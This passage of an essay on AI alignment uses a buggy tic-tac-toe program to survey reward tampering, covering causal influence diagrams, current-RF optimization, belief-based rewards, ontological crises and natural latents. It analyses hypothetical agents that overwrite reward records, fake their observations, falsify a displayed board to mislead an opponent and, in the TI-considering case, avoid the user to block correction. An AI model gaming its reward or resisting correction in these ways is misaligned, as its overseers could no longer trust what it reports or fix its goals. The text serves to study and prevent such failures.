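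*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows how much can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the screen image first, and we can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but what we can say about them may change. In Jiang's smallest example there are two equally likely situations and one action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. An earlier processing step makes the two look alike, so the system predicts 0.5 in both. If that step belongs to the environment, the reward is random with an average of 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right. If it belongs to the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations. For the same system and the same data, a standard theorem then guarantees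 an average reward of at least 0.5 if the step belongs to the environment, but only at least −0.5 if it belongs to the agent.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame". A frame fixes the system's boundary, which causal variables we use to trace the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°", so we need a further principle to decide whether that goal is meaningful. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

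They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong here. They also suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains. By that standard, the board-only model of the drawn game is worse than the model with the byte, because we can't use it to explain why X gets a reward for a draw. Developers are free to choose a boundary, but some boundaries make it impossible to describe the behaviour that worries them.

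### When leaving out the substrate is harmless

Every model leaves out most of the machine, usually without harm. The result byte is redundant if it is correct for the official position in every state the player can bring about. Only the 5,478 correct combinations out of 21,912 would then occur, so the board-only model would lose nothing by omitting the byte.

A developer can test the Markov condition by replaying the same position with different histories and checking whether the same move earns different rewards. Suppose the player can set a hidden flag on its first move that makes the line checker report a win at the end. The same move from the same board could then earn different rewards in two games, which would show that the board alone is not a complete state. Random hardware faults can also produce such differences, but a developer can model a fault as noise in the reward if the player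 can neither cause nor exploit it.

A learning algorithm also leaves things out. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, a post by Demski, one commenter argued that any learning process inside the world must miss some aspects of it, because no data point can be a full history of the universe. In supervised learning, for example, a data point is a single question with its answer, and the algorithm treats each one as independent of the rest, so it cannot model how one answer affects the next question.

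The post explains why this can be useful. If a network gave a slightly worse answer now to make a later question easier, training would penalise the worse answer. It would credit the later success to the parts of the network that answered the easier question, which need not be the parts that made it easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, does take into account how an action affects later reward, at least within an episode. If each game of tic-tac-toe is a separate episode, training gives a player little reason to tamper with a log that only affects the next game, but it fully rewards a change to the result byte in the current game.

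Training on a real machine uses the reward that the machine actually produces. If the player can reach the bug during training, any tendency to use it will therefore grow stronger, even if the developer's model has no result byte. Selection favoured the crashing moves in the Texas tournament in much the same way.

A network may also come to represent parts of the machine that its designers left out of the formal model. Wei Dai, another commenter on *Partial Agency*, described a network that learns to value a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the network's loss (the error score used in training). The reply was that this was possible but would be very surprising, because learned objectives are more likely to be simple and close to the input data, and this one requires a complex model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that training might still favour the objective about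 memory, given enough computing power and varied data, because it fits the training signal better. Neither side had experimental evidence to settle the question.

### Which variables to include

The most economical approach is to start with the board and add a variable only when something the player can do makes it necessary. For the tic-tac-toe program, that gives roughly the following list:

- the official position, worked out from the accepted moves;
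- a separate variable for each record that the player can alter and that the reward code, the player or a candidate objective depends on, such as the result byte or the screen;
- every output that the player can physically produce, including those that the rules of the game do not recognise;
- the player's policy at each step, if any output could change its weights, alter its code or crash the program.

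If the program rejects any output other than the number of an empty square, and no legal move has side effects, the list may need only the official position. If the program has the bug, the developer must add the result byte and the action that changes it. If the player can run arbitrary code on its own computer, the developer needs every item and will find it much harder to show that the list is complete.

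## Finding which objectives give a reason to alter the record

A list of variables doesn't show which of them a player would gain by changing. That depends on how the variables affect each other and on which one the objective refers to. A *causal influence diagram* shows both. It is a graph with three kinds of node:

- a square *decision node* for each choice the agent makes;
- a diamond-shaped *utility node* for each quantity the agent is trying to make as large as possible;
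- a round *chance node* for everything else.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may causally affect another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

In the drawn game of tic-tac-toe, X fills the last square and a bug lets the player overwrite the result byte. The player chooses between "play" and "play and write". A diagram of this choice has arrows from the decision to the position, from the position to the byte (through the line checker), and from the byte to the reward. The bug adds an arrow directly from the decision to the byte.

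### The path rule

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to change a variable if it can change the variable and doing so would bring more utility. Changing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a utility.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove this rule for a precisely defined "instrumental control incentive". Start with an agent that acts optimally and receives utility U. Then suppose that the variable X alone took the value it would have had under a decision d, while everything else that affects the utility stayed the same. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this makes a difference to the expected utility:

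E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Here U_{X_d} is the utility after the change to X, and both expectations allow for what the agent knows when it decides.

In the drawn game, the best decision is "play and write", which earns 1. If the byte instead held 3, its value under "play", the reward would be 0, so there is an incentive on the byte. The position also lies on a path to the reward, but there is no incentive on it because both decisions lead to the same full board.

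A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one is present. If no path goes through a variable, the agent has no incentive to control it, whatever the code computes. If there is a path, the theorem shows only that some program with the same diagram would create an incentive. The actual program might not, because an arrow means that one variable can depend on another, and in the actual code it may not.

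*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a simple sufficient condition for an objective to favor tampering. Suppose an agent can always take some action that tampers with the measurement and earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most r on average, with r below 1. Tampering then earns at least 1 − r more on average than any honest action. A tic-tac-toe player that could honestly win at most 60% of its games would gain at least 0.4 per game from a reliable write to the byte. Against an opponent that it always beats, the same player would gain nothing, although the bug and the path would still be there.

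The path rule doesn't cover side effects. A player might overwrite the log file in every game because of the way it sends its moves. If nothing connects the log to the utility, the player has no incentive to change the log, but the log is still wrong.

An agent can also have a reason to influence a variable only to make it more informative. This happens when every path from the variable to the utility passes through the agent's later decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker, where the incentives to intervene on the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information, while the incentive to intervene on physical activity is for direct control.

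### Changing the reward code or changing what it reads

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies these diagrams to tampering. It starts with the *implemented reward function*, which turns information about the state into the reward and is usually a computer program. An agent could interfere with that program or with the information the program receives.

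For *reward function tampering*, they write the reward that the agent observes at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

where S_t is the state and Θ^R_t stands for the reward code in force at that time. The intended reward is R(S_t; Θ^R_*), with a fixed Θ^R_* that correctly describes the task. The reward code can change from one step to the next with probability

P(Θ^R_{t+1} | Θ^R_t, Θ^R_*, S_t, A_t)

The next version of the reward code depends on both the user's updates and the agent's action A_t, so the diagram has a path from the action through that code to the reward. An agent tampers if it breaks the conditions under which the user expects the code to match the intended reward. One such condition might be that only the user edits the code.

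For *input tampering*, the reward code works properly but sees only an observation:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

Θ^O_t describes how the observation depends on the features of the state that matter to the task. Some variation in this relationship is normal. For example, a robot's view changes whenever it turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the intended range, and the delusion box is an extreme case of this. The path now runs from the action through Θ^O and the observation to the reward.

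In the tic-tac-toe program, editing the reward code to return 1 for a draw is reward function tampering. Overwriting the result byte is input tampering, because the reward code reads that byte. Changing the line checker could be either, depending on whether the developer counts the checker as part of the reward function.

A standard Markov decision process can't represent these distinctions. The reward code is part of the state, so reaching a state where the code rewards draws looks the same as reaching any other high-reward state. To call it tampering, someone has to specify which part of the state is the reward function and which conditions should hold.

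Input tampering raises the same difficulty. An agent that puts a picture in front of its camera changes the camera's relationship to the objects that the task is about, but not to the full state, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The designer therefore has to name the task's objects.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main example in the paper is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two of the grid's tiles hold the parameters of the reward function, each of which is either −1 or +1:

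R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Stepping on a parameter's tile switches the parameter's sign. The program starts with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes over the user's tile, the user corrects them to −1 and +1. The agent is meant neither to walk around the user nor to visit the parameter tiles.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises whatever reward it will actually receive. Its best plan is to make both parameters +1 and then collect everything.

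To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues use an idea that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. At time k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with the reward code in force at time k. In symbols, it replaces

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ^R_t) with Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ^R_k)

where m is the last time step. They call this *current-RF optimization*, with RF short for reward function. The agent might score higher under different code, but it can't change the current code in time, because that code was already in place when the agent chose its action. The method requires *query access*, meaning that the agent can ask what the current code would pay for an imagined state.

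The agent's objective may still change when the code does. An agent could push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of handling this time inconsistency (TI):

- A *TI-considering* agent predicts how changes to the code will affect its own later actions. If it now scores rocks at +1, a correction by the user would make it stop collecting them, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. The path runs from the first action through the next reward code to the second action, and from there to the state and a reward scored by the original code.
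- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions using today's code. That removes the path through the later code, along with any reason to protect or alter it.

Everitt and Hutter drew much the same contrast between the two predictions in their earlier model.

Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. Once the agent has finished moving things, it earns the following on each time step:

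| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | makes both parameters +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | avoids the user and the parameter tiles, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | passes the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent with the lowest observed reward does the task. Under the intended reward, the TI-considering agent does worse than the standard one because it never changes the parameters and keeps the wrong ones. It also walks around the user, which counts as tampering under the paper's definition.

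The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the layout, since the user happens to be on its initial path to the rocks. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. It could also change its reward by accident. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using an earlier version of the grid in which the agent can push a word that determines the reward and may then start pursuing rocks.

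Choosing between the two designs means deciding whether protecting the reward code from accidents is more important than letting the user change it. Protection is arguably more attractive for tic-tac-toe, where the definition of a win is known and fixed, than for a household robot. But that assumes the developer wrote the reward code correctly, and in the rocks-and-diamonds example the developer wrote it incorrectly.

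### Learning the intended reward

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that expect corrections and plan for them. A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent can't change the intended reward, and the feedback affects the agent's utility only through its later decisions. By the rule about information, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to learn more from it. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it will go to the user's tile as soon as it can.

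An agent that wants more information can still cause trouble. In the paper's example, it forcefully interrogates its user. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if that specification is bad, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

A *counterfactual* agent avoids that specification problem by working out what the reward code would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then optimises that reward function in the real world. The agent needs a good causal model of how the user makes updates, and it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

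### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of this prevents input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, as if someone had taped a small picture to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Scoring the future with the current reward code doesn't help, because that code also rewards fake diamonds.

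In principle, a reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations could solve this by giving reward only if the agent took one particular route that delivers the diamond. But a designer who already knows the route could simply program the agent to follow it.

Hibbard's model-based approach, detailed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is more useful. It computes utility from the agent's estimate of the state of the world, called a *belief state*, so observations affect utility only through that estimate. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the reward becomes R(B_t; Θ^R), where B_t is the belief at time t. An agent that knows it has just taped a fake diamond to its lens has no more reason than before to believe that a diamond is in the goal area.

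The diagram alone can't establish this, because it still has a path from the action through the observation and the belief to the reward. The only reason the fake diamond doesn't increase the reward is that an accurate model takes into account where it came from.

One of Hibbard's examples shows what an agent would lose by faking its observations. A true-or-false variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable. If it watches, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so on average it earns

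¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

If the agent replaces its observations with invented ones, it guesses every time and earns 0.5, so it does better by leaving its observations alone.

Hibbard notes that this argument needs an environment the agent can't fully predict. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. The rules of tic-tac-toe are deterministic, so a player benefits from watching the board because it can't be sure what its opponent will do. If it could predict every reply, it would lose nothing by not watching, but it would also gain nothing by faking the board.

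*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a related idea, illustrated with a chess agent. The agent assigns one probability to receiving the reward for a win and another to the position being a win according to the true utility function. The two probabilities should agree as long as the reward sensor works, but they differ if someone rigs the sensor to report 1 every time. The design uses this difference to remove the incentive for rigging.

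Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1) and another that represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the representation from one to the other and nobody updates the reward function, the agent will be rewarded for the opposite outcome. A TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to stop its model from changing. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, but it may still get reward from beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

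The belief also has to contain the relevant fact. If the model learns by predicting observations, representing the position helps it only if the position affects something it may observe later. A tic-tac-toe player that sees only the screen, and never sees anything after the final stroke appears, may learn to represent the final screen and nothing behind it.

### Three assumptions about the reward code

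The results about current-RF agents depend on assumptions about which arrows are missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues admit that many real settings may not fully satisfy these assumptions.

The reward function has to be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The paper mentions an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. In tic-tac-toe, an opponent program on the same computer might read the reward code, find that the player gets nothing for a draw, and predict risky play. The player could then gain by changing the code to mislead the opponent. Privacy also fails if the reward function uses so much memory that the game slows down or crashes.

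It also has to be *uninformative* about how the state will change. Suppose a developer starts paying for draws whenever a strong opponent is due to play. The player can then learn about its next opponent from a new version of the reward code. This can give a TI-considering agent a reason to interfere with the code, because the developer's reaction might reveal something useful. This assumption isn't needed for TI-ignoring agents, provided they plan as if they won't see later versions of the code.

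The last assumption is that the reward function is *state-based*, meaning that when the agent uses today's code to score a future state, the score does not depend on the reward code in force at that time. Ordinary programming could easily break this assumption. Suppose the reward code looks up the eight winning lines in a table in memory. If the agent scores an imagined future using that future's version of the table, adding a ninth line to the table raises the score. To prevent this, the agent needs a copy of today's table as well as today's code.

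### The diagram for tic-tac-toe

Now suppose a bug lets the player write to both the result byte and the screen. For the last move of a game, the diagram needs four nodes besides the utility: the player's output, the official position (worked out from the accepted moves), the byte, and the displayed score. When the program works normally, the arrows run output → position → byte → screen. The bug adds output → byte and output → screen.

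The developer can then attach the utility to different nodes and read off the paths:

| Utility depends on | Paths from the output to the utility | Can writing to a record help? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | through the position only | no |
| Result byte | through the position and byte; directly through the byte | yes, to the byte |
| Displayed score | through the position, byte and screen; through the byte and screen; directly through the screen | yes, to either |

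An objective about the reward number gives a reason to overwrite the byte, just as an objective about the byte does, because the reward code reads the byte. Current-RF optimization would remove the reason to rewrite the reward code, but not the reason to overwrite the byte, since the current code rewards a 1 regardless of how it got there.

The developer has to look for paths that reach the record without passing through the position. Checking whether some path goes through the record is not enough. Even without the bug, the byte lies on the path from the output to the byte's own objective, because an honest win also sets it to 1. Everitt and colleagues make paths that bypass the position visible by giving the relationship between the state and the observation its own node.

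Earlier in the game, the diagram must also include the opponent's reply, which changes the answer for the objective about the position. Suppose the opponent is a person who follows the game on the screen, and X has two marks in a row with the third square empty. If the player draws a false O in that square, the opponent may think the line is blocked and move elsewhere. X then completes the line with a legal move and wins according to the official record. The path runs from the output through the screen and the opponent's reply to the final position.

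Even an objective limited to the task can give a player a reason to falsify a record, if the record affects how the game goes. Rewording the objective to mention only the position doesn't remove that reason. The developer could instead take away the player's access to the screen, or show the opponent a board that the player can't alter.

The player's own use of the records is less worrying. If no one but the player reads a stored copy of the board, the copy affects the position only through the player's later moves, so a player with an objective about the position has a reason to keep the copy accurate and no reason to falsify it.

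### The agent that the diagram assumes

The diagram describes an agent that makes the best possible decisions for a stated utility. Everitt and colleagues say they focus solely on "outer alignment", meaning whether the reward used in training matches the task. They leave aside whether the trained system has learned some other objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction, calling this kind of analysis descriptive because it takes a causal graph as given and works out the incentives in it.

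An agent with an incentive may not be acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns whether gaining control over a variable would help or harm an optimal policy, while an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. The two share the same graphical criteria, so a diagram can't distinguish a player that overwrites the byte to get a reward from one whose habitual output happens to have that effect.

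The diagram also has to describe the machine correctly. *Agent Incentives* notes that the method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, doesn't compare the strength of different incentives, and is hard to apply to relationships that change over time. The causal relationships are easier to establish when they follow from the program's design, as they mostly do in tic-tac-toe, but a developer who doesn't know about the bug will leave out the arrows it adds.

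Suppose a developer does find and fix the bug before training. Every path to the reward then goes through the position, but the network could still learn an objective about the byte, which matches the position in every training game. If a later version of the program reintroduces the bug, a network with that objective would have a reason to use it, even though the diagram of its training was correct.

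## Wording an objective so that it names the game and not one of its records

A developer who trains a player can't be sure which objective the player has learned, because training scores only its moves. Suppose the developer could instead write the objective directly into the player. The obvious wording is "the position is a win for X".

A player that plans ahead has to apply the objective's wording to its own predictions of what each move will lead to, and those predictions may not be expressed as positions. A player that models the computer's memory predicts bits, one that has learned from the screen predicts pixels, and one with a more detailed model might predict voltages. The designer's encoding turns bits into positions, so a player whose model contains no bits can't use it. The objective therefore needs a *pointer*, a rule for finding the position in whatever description of the world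 the player uses.

The pointer is easy to overlook in simple programs. Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, lists "Win a chess game" among the goals that an agent can evaluate directly on things in its model. That is true of a chess program that models only a board and pieces. If the program modelled the computer it runs on, somebody would have to specify which parts of the computer are the board.

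An objective about the player's inputs, such as "my input shows a stroke through three Xs", keeps its meaning when the player's model changes, because the pixels are the same however the player explains them. Unfortunately, this makes an objective about the screen easier to keep stable than one about the game.

### Carrying an objective from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces the model in which its programmers wrote its goal. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, the goal no longer specifies which states are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, because an agent's ontology is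 the set of states and objects in its model. Defining the goal by the agent's inputs, as AIXI does, would avoid the crisis, but he finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an input for the agent. A map φ gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability for each state t of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

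U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U_old(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc compares predictions. The agent can predict an action's effect with the new model, or it can translate its state into the old model, predict there, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The two predictions should agree for every action. The same should hold if the agent starts from the old model, and both models should predict the same inputs. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

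He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best map from ten runs of the search gives the values below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old locations.

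| New location | Old location under φ | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, which is surely sensible. For the other goal, the map picks out the fourth location and gives about half value to the third, but someone who wanted "location 3" might not agree.

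Tic-tac-toe, unlike the corridor, has records that could be false. Suppose a player's old model has two endings, a win and a draw, and at the end of a game the player sees only the result on the display. The player then discovers the bug that lets it overwrite the result byte. Its new model has a third ending, a forged win, in which the game is a draw but the display shows a win. If φ mapped the forged win to the old draw, the old model would predict the wrong display with certainty, and the divergence would be infinite. So φ has to map it to the old win, and the player gives it full value. If the player had seen the board instead of the display, the forged win would have looked like a draw, so φ would have mapped it to the old draw and the player would have given it no value.

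The designer meant the old "win" state to stand for three Xs in a line, but nothing in the old model distinguished such a line from a display announcing a win, so no translation of that model can recover the distinction. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

### What the words refer to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats the same difficulty as a problem of communication between a person and an AI. Most of the things people care about are *latent variables*, parts of their model of the world that they infer instead of observing directly. Trees are latent variables, and so is the position in a game for someone following it on a screen. People care about the real values of these variables and not just their own estimates, so they want others to be happy, not just look happy.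 But a latent variable belongs to a model and may not correspond to anything outside it. In Wentworth's example, a person values the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means here.

Asking people for their preferences doesn't solve the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person doesn't notice that a genocide is taking place in one of them, and the AI concludes that people mainly want atrocities kept out of the news. The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but then the person has to predict their effects. In tic-tac-toe, a developer who ranks screenshots will rank a doctored win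 as highly as a real one. To avoid this by ranking the player's outputs, the developer has to know already that one of them overwrites the result byte.

A game is much easier to define than ghosts or happiness, because the designer can write down what the position corresponds to, with an encoding, an operating range and a rule for disputes. The designer must still find the same variable in the player's model, a step that belief-based rewards also require.

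### Pointing with examples

A designer who can't describe the position in the player's terms might identify it with examples. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares three ways of doing this, illustrating them with a system meant to build bridges.

The simplest way to specify a task such as building a bridge is to train a classifier on the system's observations, so that it separates successful bridge-building from everything else. The system can then satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designer can add that trick to the training examples as a failure, but can't anticipate every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

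Demski's next option, *model-utility learning*, separates the model from the goal. The system first learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well. A classifier then learns the goal from labelled examples, but its input is the state of the model instead of the observations. If the system considers a new trick, its model will represent a video and no bridge, so the classifier can reject the plan for that reason. This also offers an answer to ontological crises, because when the model changes, the designer retrains the classifier on the original examples as the new model describes them.

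The flaw is in the labels. Suppose a person labels 1,000 finished boards as wins or non-wins for X and gets ten of them wrong. "Three Xs in a line" fits 990 of the labels. "The person recorded this board as a win" fits all 1,000, and a good enough model of the world will include the labelling. If every label were correct, the two hypotheses would fit equally well. Adding more correctly labelled examples wouldn't separate them, because each board's label is always the one the person recorded.

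A commenter asked whether this is just overfitting, like a system that learns the piano in a green room and takes the room to be part of the task. The mistakes are similar, but the designer can correct the piano player by adding examples from other rooms. Adding labelled examples can't correct this mistake in the same way, because every one of them has a label.

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses may still choose the right one, because "three Xs in a line" is short, while the hypothesis about labels needs a model of the person who made them. This is reassuring for tic-tac-toe, where perfect labels are easy to produce, but much less so for tasks where people mislabel things in predictable ways.

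Demski's last option is to have people judge the hypotheses directly, for example by classifying invented cases. The system might describe a game in which X completes a row but nobody is there to record it, and ask whether X has won. A "yes" rules out the hypothesis about labels. But the system has to explain the contents of its model in terms that people understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box".

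### What the records have in common

A different approach looks for variables that any good model would have to contain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners that make the same predictions about some observable parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one reasoner can be certain that the other's variables determine its own.

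Their answer is that the variable must satisfy two conditions, which make it a *natural latent*. Mediation requires that the parts be independent once we know the variable. Redundancy requires that we can determine the variable from more than one subset of the parts. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Measuring any moderately sized chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of a distant one.

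A variable can be redundant in a stronger or weaker sense. The formal definition requires each part alone to determine the variable. The weaker sense requires only that we can still recover the variable after dropping any one part. For example, the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times can be estimated from any 999 of the rolls.

For tic-tac-toe, let the parts be the board bits in memory, the log of moves and the screen. Mediation requires that

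P(memory, log, screen | position) = P(memory | position) × P(log | position) × P(screen | position)

This holds if the position accounts for everything the three records share. Each record can also have details of its own. If X has the top left and top middle squares and O has the centre and bottom right, the moves could have been played in four different orders, and only the log shows which. The position also satisfies both versions of redundancy, because any one record is enough to work it out.

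The result alone is not a natural latent of these records. If we know only that X has won, the memory still gives us a lot of information about the screen, since both contain the same arrangement of marks. To define an objective, we would therefore have to find the position first and then check it against the eight winning lines.

Small features of the program can make mediation fail. If the screen highlights the latest move, the log and the screen share information that the position doesn't include. Adding the latest move to the variable repairs mediation, but which move came last can't be determined from the memory alone, so the enlarged variable is natural under the drop-one version but not under the strict one.

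Now suppose the player falsifies some of the records after the last move of a game that X has not won:

| Records altered to show a win for X | What the other records give when we drop one |
|---|---|
| None | the real position every time |
| Screen | the real position if we drop the screen; otherwise a conflict |
| Memory and screen | the false position if we drop the log; otherwise a conflict |
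| All three | the false position every time |

If the player alters one of the three records, the other two still agree on the real position. If it alters two of them to match, the false position has the majority, although the conflict with the third record shows that something has gone wrong. If it alters all three to show the same win for X, an objective that points to "what these records have in common" is satisfied. A designer can include more records, such as a copy on the opponent's computer, but that helps only if the player can't alter them.

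The two conditions describe the records' usual behaviour, so they give no way to resolve a conflict. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow errors, but the errors only have to be small on average. If the screen shows a wrong position in 1% of games, someone who sees only the screen is uncertain about the position by at most 0.2 bits on average, compared with up to 12.4 bits for someone who sees nothing. By that measure the screen is an excellent record, but a player that benefits from the errors will try to make them much more common.

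Natural latents are more helpful when the system's model changes. With just the memory and the screen as records, a new model might explain the connection between them with voltages instead of squares. The variables it uses to connect them must carry everything the two records share, including the position, so those variables must determine the position. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Another reasoner could always use the raw memory or the raw screen as its latent variable, so the position has to be recoverable from each for the guarantee to hold.

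The guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about the records and to divide them into the same parts. It shows only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it. Natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions a first step. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone studying this work, criticizes the literature for reusing the same few examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. The post sets mathematical concepts aside for now, and a tic-tac-toe position is partly a mathematical concept, although its records are ordinary physical things.

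### Naming a computation

Vanessa Kosoy's theory of *infra-Bayesian physicalism* assigns value to the computations that physical processes carry out, rather than to the processes themselves (Kosoy and Appel, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, 2021). The objective therefore doesn't need to refer to a physical thing. It is a *loss*, a number to keep small, that depends on which computations the universe runs and what results they give.

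This requires a definition of what it means for the universe to run a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the example of 7 × 9. If we don't know the answer, we can list possibilities such as 16, 42 and 63. The universe has run the computation if the physical facts are compatible with only one of these answers, as when someone has worked out the product on a calculator or set out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. It hasn't run the computation if nothing physical depends on the answer.

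In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that the universe runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. If the world would look only partly different, the universe runs the program with some probability. This test is related to the conditionals that philosophers use to avoid counting a rock as a computer.

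A reasoner who is certain that 7 × 9 is 63 can't make sense of a world in which it is 16. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory handles this by using a set of probability distributions, including some in which the answer is different. The agent then chooses the plan whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest.

This gives a way to distinguish a game from a doctored display. Kosoy mentions a number on a computer screen, which is connected to a computation because we expect the screen to show whatever the result turns out to be. If the player has forced a display to show a win, it would show one whatever result the rules gave, so it doesn't depend on the rules.

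Kosoy and Appel define such an objective for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The objective might be to produce as many gliders (small moving patterns) as possible. A stretch of history counts only if it includes everything its later cells depended on, back to the start, and if the universe runs the rule at every step. They suggest treating diamonds similarly, with a theory of physics in place of the rule, but leave theories that involve chance as an open problem.

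For tic-tac-toe, the loss would be 0 if the universe runs the rules from an empty board, through a legal sequence of moves, to a win for X, and 1 otherwise. A bit-flip that creates a third X isn't a move, so the resulting board doesn't count. The designer has to name the whole sequence. If the loss mentioned only the line checker, a corrupted board would satisfy it, because the machine would run the checker on that board and get a win.

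The 2021 version has a restriction, the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never increase the loss, so if the universe contains several copies of what an agent cares about, only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel call this the most objectionable feature of the theory, and the 2025 post changes the definitions to remove it.

### Four cases

The proposals are easier to compare on situations that a developer might actually meet:

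- The same program is running on a second machine. X wins there and loses here.
- The player sets up an imaginary game in its own memory and wins it.
- Someone edits the line checker so that the top left, top right and bottom middle squares count as a ninth line. X has all three at the end of a drawn game.
- The developer moves an unfinished game to a new computer, which stores the board differently, and X wins there.

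A developer running a tournament would presumably count only the win on the new computer. The table shows whether each proposal would count X as the winner.

| | De Blanc's map | Classifier on the model's state | Natural latent of the three records | Loss over computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on a second machine | no, if the player's inputs come only from this game | depends on the examples | no | yes |
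| Imaginary win | only if it reaches the player's inputs | depends on the examples | only if it reaches the records | yes |
| Ninth line | yes, if the player sees the announced result | no, if the examples cover such boards | no, if the objective has its own list of lines | no |
| Win on new hardware | yes, if inputs and moves stay the same | probably, but old examples can't settle it | yes, once someone names the new records | yes |

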